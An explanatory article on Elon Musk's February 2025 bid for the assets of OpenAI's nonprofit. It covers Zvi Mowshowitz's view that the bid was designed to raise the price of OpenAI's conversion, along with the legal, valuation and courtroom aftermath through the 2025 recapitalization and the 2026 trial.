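# Zvi Mowshowitz on Elon Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI's nonprofit

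## What did OpenAI's nonprofit own in early 2025, and why did it need a price?

On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was then preparing to free its business from the charity's control, which required paying the charity for whatever it gave up. Nobody had yet settled the price. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Musk expected a refusal and bid to make the conversion more expensive.

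Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter he describes as primarily about AI, which includes a long weekly survey of the field. He publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control months before Musk's bid. When Reuters reported the plan in September 2024, he published a post under "The Mask Comes Off", a title he uses for posts on OpenAI's conduct. In that week's newsletter, he called the plan "a blatant breach of the fiduciary duties of the board", meaning the directors' legal duty to serve the charity's purpose.

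### A charity with a company underneath it

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024). By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need roughly $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donations would not bring in that much, so the leaders created a business that could take investors' money.

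Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofit law at UCLA, described the resulting structure in a late 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit stayed at the top and ran a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, through a general partner, the entity that makes a partnership's decisions. Employees and early investors held stakes in OpenAI LP. The partnership sat above an operating company, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft invested. Chan Loui thinks newer investors came in through other subsidiaries, though outsiders cannot see how. The distinctions between these lower layers hardly matter for the question of price, so one can think of them together as the for-profit.

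The arrangement was unusual because it had a profit cap, a limit on how much any investor could earn. An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) wrote in *OpenAI LP* that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Taken at face value, that means most of the value would go to the nonprofit if OpenAI succeeded.

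OpenAI negotiated a profit cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds, so the cap was not 100 times for everybody, as many accounts say. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what little is known about those rounds. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently speaking of new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. The increase matters because a cap growing at that rate doubles in about four years, and the nonprofit's share begins only once investors have reached their limit.

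Microsoft's cap is also uncertain. Chan Loui put it at 100 times, which would let Microsoft earn $1 trillion on a $10 billion investment before the nonprofit received any excess. But Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the initial round, which had the 100-times cap, and that later backers would have different caps.

### The claim on profits and the control of the company

The nonprofit therefore held two quite different assets. The first, a claim on OpenAI's future profits, had produced nothing so far. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to New York Times figures summarized by CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. The nonprofit reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022. Its claim would pay off most if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which OpenAI described to investors as its goal.

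Outsiders could not tell how large this claim was. OpenAI stated in a tax filing that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Chan Loui inferred from this, in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, that the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and the agreements that might settle the question were not public.

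The nonprofit's other asset was control. Its board governed the for-profit and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which Microsoft would have no rights to the technology. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him less than five days later, when employees and investors revolted. This gave good reason to doubt that the board could use its legal power against the people who ran and funded the company.

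Control is much harder to price than profits. A claim on profits is a financial asset, however speculative, and the nonprofit could swap it for cash or shares of the same value. Control put the nonprofit in charge of a company building the technology the charity existed to guide. Chan Loui doubted that money could replace this: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare."

### The conversion plan

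On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would no longer control the company. It would receive shares in the PBC at a valuation from independent financial advisors and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. In the announcement, OpenAI described the existing structure's capped profit shares but did not specify what would happen to them. Fortune (2024) noted that any limit on investors' returns was likely to change under a more traditional structure.

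OpenAI said the reason was money. It said the 2019 estimate of $10 billion had turned out far too low, and that major companies were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Investors were willing to back OpenAI, but at that scale they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

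Investors had already put this preference into a contract. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not change its structure within two years, as Axios reported in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). According to Transformer, OpenAI would also owe 9% interest.

This is a reasonable enough argument for giving new investors ordinary shares, but a weaker one for lifting the caps on earlier investors, who had already given OpenAI their money on capped terms years before. Mowshowitz made this objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* in October 2025.

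People also disagree about how much of the old mission a PBC would preserve. OpenAI said a PBC must balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. Chan Loui said a PBC is allowed not to maximize profit, but its public purpose is aspirational and far less binding than the duties that tax law and state nonprofit law impose on a charity.

### Why the nonprofit had to receive a fair price

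A charity's directors hold its assets for a purpose, and they may not transfer those assets to private owners for less than fair market value, the full price the assets would fetch. Directors who knowingly accept less breach their duty to the charity. Without this rule, anyone who installed a friendly board could strip a charity for personal gain.

OpenAI planned to pay the nonprofit in shares, not cash. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an explainer that the blogger Scott Alexander published in March 2025, illustrates how this could work. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. After the exchange, the nonprofit's shares are worth $40 billion, a gain of $10 billion, and the owners of the other 60% hold $60 billion. The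 example ignores existing investors' claims on OpenAI, so its numbers can't be used to estimate the real deal. But removing the nonprofit's control makes the company more valuable to investors, and the two sides were bargaining over the price because it determines who gets that increase.

Lawyers disagreed on whether the nonprofit had to be paid separately for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that a buyer has no legal obligation to pay for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the company's value. On her view, the dispute is about the size of the nonprofit's claim on profits. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz held that the nonprofit must be compensated for everything of value it loses, including control. If they are right, the nonprofit could be badly underpaid even if its profit claim is valued correctly.

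Some critics went further and argued that no price could justify the conversion. They said OpenAI's charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a large fund for hospitals and schools, however welcome, would serve a different purpose. The advocacy group Encode made this case in a December 2024 court brief, calling control over the development of AGI a "priceless" charitable asset.

### Who could enforce the rule

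Enforcement fell mainly to two state officials. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", as the state's announcement in Delaware News (2025) puts it. Kathleen Jennings, who held the office, opened a review of the planned conversion on October 9, 2024. In a court brief that December she listed what she had to examine, which Garrison Lovely summarizes in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*:

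- whether the deal would impair the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets
- whether the new for-profit would keep to that purpose
- whether the directors were meeting their duties
- whether the deal passed Delaware's "entire fairness" test, under which both the price and the way the parties reached it must be fair

Jennings could ask OpenAI to modify the deal or ask a Delaware court to stop it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a say because OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its assets in the state. He could sue if the directors failed the nonprofit, and OpenAI needed his approval for the transition, according to a Reuters story on Fidelity's site, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

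It was unclear how hard either of them would push. The Astral Codex Ten explainer describes attorneys general as reluctant to second-guess a board unless the fraud is clear, which would leave OpenAI a wide range of prices it could defend. Horwitz was more pessimistic, warning that with sums like $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak".

Much therefore depended on the nonprofit's board, which was in an awkward position because it controlled both sides of the sale. It was selling on the nonprofit's behalf, but it also governed the for-profit, whose investors and staff would keep every dollar the nonprofit failed to obtain. In a fair sale, each side normally has its own representatives. Altman was one of the nine directors and also ran the company that was seeking independence from the nonprofit. Seven of the nine had joined within the previous year, after the failed attempt to remove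 him. Chan Loui told Transformer that the common understanding was that the directors were friendly to Altman, and that those who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left.

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only directors without a financial stake in the for-profit could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it, so Altman qualified even though he was its chief executive and had interests in companies that did business with it. Reuters had also reported that he would receive equity for the first time under the new structure. The usual remedy would be for the nonprofit to hire its own valuers and lawyers to negotiate the price with the investors' side, but Transformer judged that unlikely with this board.

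Reported figures for what the nonprofit would receive were provisional. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to give it at least a quarter of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times put the figure at around $30 billion, with no final price decided. Others used a round $40 billion. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and the owner of its rival xAI, was already suing to block the conversion when he offered more than twice the highest of these figures.

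## What did Musk offer, and how did Mowshowitz read it?

### The offer and the refusal

On February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent. Musk's company xAI and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion "in cash" for OpenAI's operating assets, which news reports rounded to $97.4 billion. They set a deadline of May 10 and asked for access to the company's facilities, books and records, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*. Toberoff said the group would match or exceed any higher bid.

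OpenAI (2025) listed the backers in a later court filing. Besides xAI, they included Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides, Vy Capital, Joe Lonsdale's venture firm 8VC and entertainment executive Ari Emanuel's investment fund. Others remained anonymous. Some of the backers already held large stakes in Musk's companies.

News reports often described this as a bid for the nonprofit. Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that nobody can buy a nonprofit itself, and assumed that Musk wanted everything it owned, chiefly its control of the for-profit and its claim on profits above the caps. On that reading, Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would have kept their stakes, and the $97.4 billion would have paid only for what the nonprofit owned. Investors had valued the whole company at $157 billion the previous October.

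Musk presented the offer as a rescue. In a statement quoted by MishTalk, he said it was time for OpenAI to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". He added that xAI had already made its chatbot, Grok, open source.

Altman declined the same day on X, which Musk had bought when it was still Twitter. He offered instead to "buy twitter for $9.74 billion if you want", a tenth of Musk's figure. Musk replied, "Swindler". Altman then told CNBC that Musk was probably trying to slow down a competitor, and told OpenAI's staff that the board intended to make clear it had no interest in the "supposed 'bid'", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*.

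On Wednesday, February 12, OpenAI's lawyers gave the letter to the court in Musk's existing lawsuit and argued that it undercut his case. They said he had claimed that nobody could transfer the charity's assets for private gain, but now wanted the charity to transfer them to himself and his investors. Musk's lawyers responded that he would withdraw the bid if the board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets" by halting the conversion, as Botros (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid*.

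The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition", according to Ghaffary and Metz (2025) in *'OpenAI is not for sale'*.

### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz discussed the bid in *The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales*, a post about three recent OpenAI episodes. He had already called the plan to pay the nonprofit about $40 billion potentially the largest theft in human history, so he welcomed anything that might raise the price. "This offer is designed to be rejected," he wrote. He thought that nobody involved would accept it or believed OpenAI might. As he read it, the point of the bid was that OpenAI would now have to pay the nonprofit much closer to what it was worth if it still wanted to convert.

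Other writers read the bid the same way. Mowshowitz referred his readers to Lovely, who described it as an attempt to disrupt the restructuring. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that Musk had more than doubled what the for-profit would have to pay for independence from the nonprofit, at little cost to himself because OpenAI was never going to accept the bid.

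Mowshowitz also did not believe Musk's stated aim of making OpenAI's models open source. That would mean publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone could then copy and modify the models, and OpenAI could not take them back. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone could see Grok's weights "running around the internet". This was more a jab than proof, and it conflicts with Musk's claim that Grok was open source. The Mendocino Voice reported that at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer elicited testimony that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. Musk could still have been right about older versions, but xAI was evidently not following the policy he proposed for OpenAI.

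There was also a financial reason for doubt. In *Does Elon Musk Actually Want To Buy OpenAI?*, Alex Kantrowitz (2025) noted that giving away the technology would make it hard to reward investors who had put up billions of dollars for it.

Mowshowitz thought the plan was "complete insanity" if Musk meant it. He argued that OpenAI could not be both open source and focused on safety unless it dismantled its most advanced models. Releasing their weights, he wrote, would endanger American national security and greatly increase the risk of human extinction. He mentioned extinction only in parentheses, explaining that he was appealing to what actually motivates people. He stated these dangers without arguing for them, so the post would not persuade a reader who favors open models. He wanted Musk's price to influence the deal but did not want Musk to get the company.

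He then considered how OpenAI might defend a lower price. One likely argument was that the company is nothing without its people, who would all quit if Musk took over. Mowshowitz thought they probably would. OpenAI made a related point in a later court filing, noting that Musk had removed about 80% of Twitter's workforce within six months of buying it. If the staff left, Musk would get much less than he had paid for, and OpenAI could say his figure was too high. But the argument works only against a buyer the staff would refuse to work for. A buyer they would follow, such as the PBC OpenAI was planning, would get both the assets and the workforce, and might reasonably pay more.

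Altman could also start again elsewhere. Mowshowitz recalled that Altman had essentially threatened to do this during the 2023 attempt to remove him, and considered the threat credible. This raised the possibility that Altman could accept the $97 billion, wreck the company on his way out and rebuild it elsewhere, leaving Musk with the remains. Mowshowitz found the scheme interesting in theory, but thought it unlikely and not worth considering given the risk. He did not mention that the money would belong to the nonprofit, so Altman could not simply take it to a new company.

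Mowshowitz added that any board member could sue if they thought the nonprofit was getting less than fair value. This was unlikely, since the board was widely seen as friendly to Altman, but a director who wanted to sue could now point to a specific offer.

### The comparison with a Harberger tax

Mowshowitz called the effect of the bid "a form of a Harberger tax". Under such a tax, owners declare what their property is worth and pay a percentage of that value each year, but they must sell to anyone who offers the declared price.

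If the tax rate is 2% and a baker declares that her shop is worth $500,000, she pays $10,000 a year. She could declare $200,000 and pay only $4,000, but then anyone could force her to sell the shop for $200,000. The tax discourages her from declaring too much, and the risk of a forced sale from declaring too little.

OpenAI was in a loosely similar position. Its leaders wanted a low value for the nonprofit's assets, but Musk's bid made that risky. A $40 billion valuation would be hard to justify when somebody was offering $97.4 billion.

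The comparison to a Harberger tax fails because OpenAI's board was free to refuse Musk at any price. Under a real Harberger tax, he could have forced a sale at $40 billion and would have had no reason to offer more than twice as much. His bid could only embarrass the board and give regulators something to ask about.

Mowshowitz thought the bid showed the "key problem" with a Harberger tax. Someone who hates you, or wants to extort money from you, can threaten to buy something you depend on just to ruin your operation. In the bakery example, a rival across the street could pay the $500,000 and close the shop. The building might be worth no more than that to anyone else, but the baker would lose her business. To protect herself, she would have to declare a much higher price and pay tax on it every year, so the tax would cost people with rich enemies the most.

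OpenAI certainly had an adversary in Musk. Mowshowitz's objection works well against a tax that forces owners to sell, but it applies less strongly to this bid because the board could refuse. Musk could still impose delay, legal expenses and a higher price for the conversion. Mowshowitz considered the higher price a benefit, since he thought the nonprofit was about to be robbed.

### The pressure on OpenAI

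Directors of a nonprofit have no general duty to take the highest bid, and OpenAI's board could refuse Musk if it believed his ownership would harm the mission. The financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted in the newsletter *Elon bids to buy OpenAI, AI in Paris, DOGE, Gelephu*, doubted that any nonprofit board had ever faced such a situation. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought OpenAI's directors were on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but he told Bloomberg that they could not ignore what the bid meant for the value of the nonprofit's assets.

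This mattered because the directors were planning to part with those assets anyway. Musk's offer gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with whatever the nonprofit received in the conversion. Nolan wrote that California could block the deal if it judged OpenAI's payment too low in light of the bid. The board's objections to Musk would not resolve that concern, because a director might reasonably think both that Musk would be a terrible owner and that the assets were worth $97.4 billion.

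A higher payment would be expensive for the other shareholders. OpenAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion. At that valuation, $40 billion in shares would be about 13% of the company, while $97.4 billion would be about 32%. The difference would have to come from current and future investors, whose money OpenAI needed. Kantrowitz thought the sum might make the separation impossible.

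Regulators nevertheless had reasons to give Musk's price less weight. A competitor may pay extra to weaken a rival, so his price could exceed what the assets would earn for an ordinary buyer. He had also offered to withdraw. According to OpenAI, none of the investors had examined the business before bidding, and the letter contained no evidence that they had the money. The bid was therefore evidence that the planned payment needed a better justification, but it did not set a minimum price that OpenAI legally had to meet.

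### Did Musk mean it?

On February 13, Kantrowitz emailed Toberoff to suggest that Musk had no real interest in buying OpenAI. Toberoff replied four minutes later: "That's completely wrong." Kantrowitz remained skeptical, partly because Musk had offered the day before to drop the bid and was still suing to stop the conversion.

The offer to withdraw also complicates Mowshowitz's reading. If Musk mainly wanted to get the nonprofit a better price, he had little reason to drop his bid in exchange for no sale. It looks more as though he wanted to prevent the conversion and was using the price as an obstacle. Mowshowitz allowed for both aims, calling the bid a "giant monkey wrench" meant to raise the price and to stop what he saw as theft.

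OpenAI countersued on April 9, 2025, calling the bid a "sham" and accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships. It said Musk wanted to disrupt the restructuring, frighten investors and employees, and help xAI catch up. OpenAI also said it had to hire advisers, commission legal and financial analyses, and divert employees' time to deal with an offer it recognized as a feint.

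Its most telling evidence was a CNBC interview with Ron Baron, the investor behind Baron Capital. By OpenAI's account, Baron admitted that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He also suggested that the purpose was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. If Baron understood the plan correctly, Musk may have wanted information as well as a higher price. The letter's request for books and records fits this, but buyers routinely ask for such access, so the request alone is weak evidence.

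OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. This allegation is weaker, because the offer was $97.375 billion, which matches the name only after rounding, and OpenAI cited a newspaper column for the connection.

In its counterclaims, OpenAI largely agreed with Mowshowitz about what Musk was doing, though it considered this an injury and he saw it as a benefit. Among other things, it complained that Musk had tried to "artificially" raise the floor for valuing the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit was one of the parties making the counterclaims, so it was complaining, alongside the business it controlled, about an effort to raise the value of its own property. OpenAI could answer that a false price might also hurt the nonprofit by damaging the company it partly owned. But the complaint illustrates why critics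 doubted that anyone was bargaining for the nonprofit alone.

In August 2025, OpenAI told the court that Musk had acknowledged under oath discussing possible financing for the bid with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, CTV News reported. Messages between the two men became public in March 2026. On February 3, 2025, a week before the offer, Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*. Zuckerberg suggested talking live, but neither he nor Meta joined the bid.

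This is some evidence that Musk wanted the bid to be financially credible, but it does not show that he expected to complete the purchase. Zuckerberg's money would also make an offer meant only to raise the price look stronger.

The closest thing to a confirmation of Mowshowitz's reading of the bid's purpose came at the trial on April 30, 2026, from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money. Birchall testified that Altman was on both sides of the negotiation and was trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, he said Musk's side had bid to account properly for the nonprofit's value and "create a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider.

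But Birchall was a poor witness on the subject. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early and questioned him herself. He said he had only the overall price to offer when he called prospective investors, and that the figure had come from the legal team, not from Musk. He could not recall anyone besides Toberoff producing an analysis behind it. The judge told him he was "not very convincing". The next day she said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, as Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. His account may still reflect what Musk's lawyers had told him, but it isn't first-hand evidence of Musk's intentions.

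Toberoff admitted to the judge that he had written the note prompting the question. She criticized him for eliciting "waste of time" testimony, according to Atkins (2026), in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*. During pretrial questioning, Musk's lawyers had objected to questions about the bid on the ground that communications with lawyers were confidential. That objection would be harder to defend now that Birchall had called the bid strictly a business deal. The court had blocked discovery into the bid before the trial, so OpenAI had little chance to test either claim.

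Musk's testimony that day was less specific. Asked about gathering investors after he had sued, he replied, "They were trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them," according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. This sounds as if he wanted to block a transaction more than make an acquisition. It is still compatible with Toberoff's claim that the offer was real, because buying the assets would also have stopped Altman from converting the company.

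By the time the trial ended, no court had decided whether Musk's bid was a sham. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. She found that his publicity for the bid was too far removed from arguing a case in court to qualify for litigation privilege, which protects statements made as part of a lawsuit, according to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Her decision let OpenAI pursue its accusation but did not determine whether it was true. The jury's verdict in May 2026 concerned Musk's claims against OpenAI, which it found he had filed too late.

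## Was the nonprofit worth more than OpenAI meant to pay, and what did it get?

Musk offered more than twice what OpenAI was reportedly planning to pay its nonprofit. If Mowshowitz is right about what the nonprofit owned, even Musk's price was too low. Mowshowitz wrote about the nonprofit's value in October 2024, in *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?*, and again a year later, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. He thought the nonprofit held most of OpenAI's expected profits, and that its control of the company had additional value.

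### Profits above the caps

The nonprofit was entitled to the profits left after investors reached their caps, so the value of its claim depended on how much they would take first. Matt Levine's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024) sets out the order of payment, using Wall Street Journal reporting on Microsoft's contract. Early investors would receive the first $194 million of profit, and Microsoft would take 75% of the next $17.3 billion. Microsoft would then take 49% until it reached its cap, while employees got 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%. After that, all further profit would go to the nonprofit.

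Levine did not know what the cap was, so for illustration he assumed that Microsoft could earn ten times the $13.75 billion it had invested. Microsoft would then reach its cap when OpenAI's total profits came to about $272 billion.

Levine then made a rough calculation that leaves out the cases in which the nonprofit gets rich. It treats OpenAI's $157 billion valuation as the profit the company would earn, which means applying the caps to an average of the possible outcomes. Microsoft came out with about 52%. The same method gives the nonprofit less than $3 billion, which would make a payment of $40 billion look generous. But investors were betting on a company that might fail or might earn trillions, and if it earned trillions, the nonprofit would collect nearly all of it.

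Mowshowitz's argument depends on the possibility that OpenAI's profits will exceed $1 trillion. He wrote in October 2025 that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits beyond that first $1 trillion. He quoted a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth, that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion and left Microsoft with less than 1%. Mowshowitz called this "deeply silly" as a valuation but agreed with the general point. He did not say how likely the trillion-dollar outcomes were, which one would need to know to work out what the nonprofit's claim was worth. He also cited the $272 billion as Levine's estimate of the old cap, although Levine had written that he had "no idea" what Microsoft's cap was.

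The investors' behavior is better evidence. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Lovely pointed out that if trillion-dollar profits were out of reach, the caps would be irrelevant, yet investors reportedly pushed to remove them. This suggests that the profits above the caps were worth having, but not how much they were worth. Some later investors apparently had much lower caps, which they might have wanted removed even if they expected far smaller profits.

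### The price of control

Control was even harder to value. Transformer reported in late 2024 that valuation experts could not tell whether OpenAI owed the nonprofit closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The nonprofit's tax filing seemed to imply that it had a right to no more than half the profits. If so, its share of a $157 billion company would be worth at most $78.5 billion, excluding the value of control.

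On the day of Musk's bid, Lovely estimated in Obsolete how much control of OpenAI was worth. He used the control premium, the extra price a buyer pays, beyond the value of a company's shares, for the power to run it. He wrote that it is typically 20% to 30% of the company's value but can reach 70%. Taking 20% and 70% of the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, he got $60 billion to $210 billion.

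That range is wide mostly because it includes the exceptional 70% figure. Typical premiums give $60 billion to $90 billion, but they come from ordinary takeovers, in which the buyer can run the company for its own profit. OpenAI's nonprofit could not legally do that. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that if AGI arrived within five years, control could conceivably be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", which is hard to use in a negotiation.

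SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was meanwhile discussing an investment that valued OpenAI at $260 billion. Mowshowitz later argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Half of a company worth $260 billion to $300 billion is $130 billion to $150 billion, well above Musk's offer of $97.4 billion. Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded just after the bid, that the offer might be good if OpenAI was valued at $156 billion but perhaps not if it was valued at $260 billion.

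### Whether the board had to take the bid

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company would have had less freedom to refuse. Under the Revlon rule, which the state's supreme court set in a 1986 case about a takeover fight over the cosmetics company, directors who decide to sell control of a company must seek the best price they can reasonably get for its shareholders. They cannot choose a lower bid merely because they prefer the bidder.

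A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. Chan Loui thought OpenAI's board had to consider Musk's offer because it had announced that it would restructure and compensate the nonprofit. The board could refuse, but it would need reasons. It could ask whether Musk had the money, whom he would appoint to the board, and whether the charity's purpose would suffer. She added that Musk might propose leading AI experts for the board who had no financial stake and would be hard to object to. She also thought Altman had made a mistake by refusing on X within hours, since the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board.

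Although the board could refuse a high price, it was still not free to accept a low one. Horwitz and Chan Loui both thought the charity must be paid for losing control, and Horwitz told Transformer that OpenAI's legal arrangement was "very carefully structured" to protect that control.

The mission was the board's best reason for refusing Musk, but it also weakened the case for the board's own plan. If control of OpenAI was too important to sell to Musk, it is hard to see why the nonprofit should give it up to other investors. Chan Loui explained that a charity can change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new purpose must stay as close as possible to the old. OpenAI could argue that its original purpose had become impracticable because investors would not fund AGI under a nonprofit's control. She called this "a very tough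 hurdle", and thought a foundation for health care, education and science was not a close substitute anyway.

A bid can still be evidence of value after the board refuses it. If a homeowner turns down $500,000 because the buyer would demolish the house, then sells it to her brother for $200,000, she still has to explain the lower price. Chan Loui expected the attorneys general to judge Musk's offer by the proof of funding he produced. OpenAI's own offer raised a similar question, because it planned to pay in shares of uncertain value.

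### What the nonprofit got

In early May 2025, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would still become a PBC and lose its profit caps, but the nonprofit would control it and become a large shareholder. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Mowshowitz called the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable", provided OpenAI implemented it fairly. He expected commercial interests to keep pushing for more control and more of the profits. He thought the directors, though friendly to Altman, were professional enough that there were real limits to what they would accept. A reader replied that the same directors had been about to approve the original plan. Axios argued in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025)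 that a future board could in theory dismiss the company's leaders again, as in 2023, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely.

OpenAI left the size of the stake open for four months. On September 11, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that it would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares.

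Both attorneys general attached conditions. Under Delaware's terms, the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least one other director who is not on that board.

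California's agreement bars the committee from considering shareholder returns, competition or market timing. The nonprofit must approve any change to the PBC's mission and any sale of its material assets. It must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and pay for any experts he hires to review the change. OpenAI agreed to stay in California.

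### "Potentially the largest theft in human history"

Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. He thought one could plausibly argue for a loss of more than $500 billion, but left the full calculation to others. He thought news reports that called the deal a win for the nonprofit were right only in comparison with OpenAI's earlier plan. He compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half.

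Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the terms on control. He wrote that they were better than he had expected and, if they held, would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. He especially welcomed the committee's power to stop a release without giving a reason. He wished the nonprofit could appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly, and he doubted that its board, which he considered captured by Altman, would use the powers it had.

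He also corrected his initial assumption that investors' $500 billion valuation of OpenAI excluded the nonprofit's share. The post understates how much this correction affects his estimates. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, the nonprofit could have lost at most $370 billion, even if it had originally owned everything. His higher estimate therefore requires a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion at which OpenAI hoped to go public.

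If investors took the first $272 billion, the cap Levine assumes, and the nonprofit got the rest, what the nonprofit receives would depend heavily on OpenAI's eventual value.

| OpenAI's total value | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $272 billion | $0 | $71 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

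The new stake is worth more than the old claim only if OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion. At a value of $1 trillion, the nonprofit is $468 billion worse off. At $500 billion, it is only $98 billion worse off, much less than Mowshowitz's lower estimate. But if OpenAI has an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, its expected value is still $500 billion and the 26% stake is still worth $130 billion, while the old claim is worth $364 billion. The gap is then $234 billion, close to his $250 billion.

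The illustration leaves out control and dilution. The foundation's 26% shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares, though under the old structure new investors would also have been paid before the nonprofit. The illustration also counts money earned over many years as if it all arrived today.

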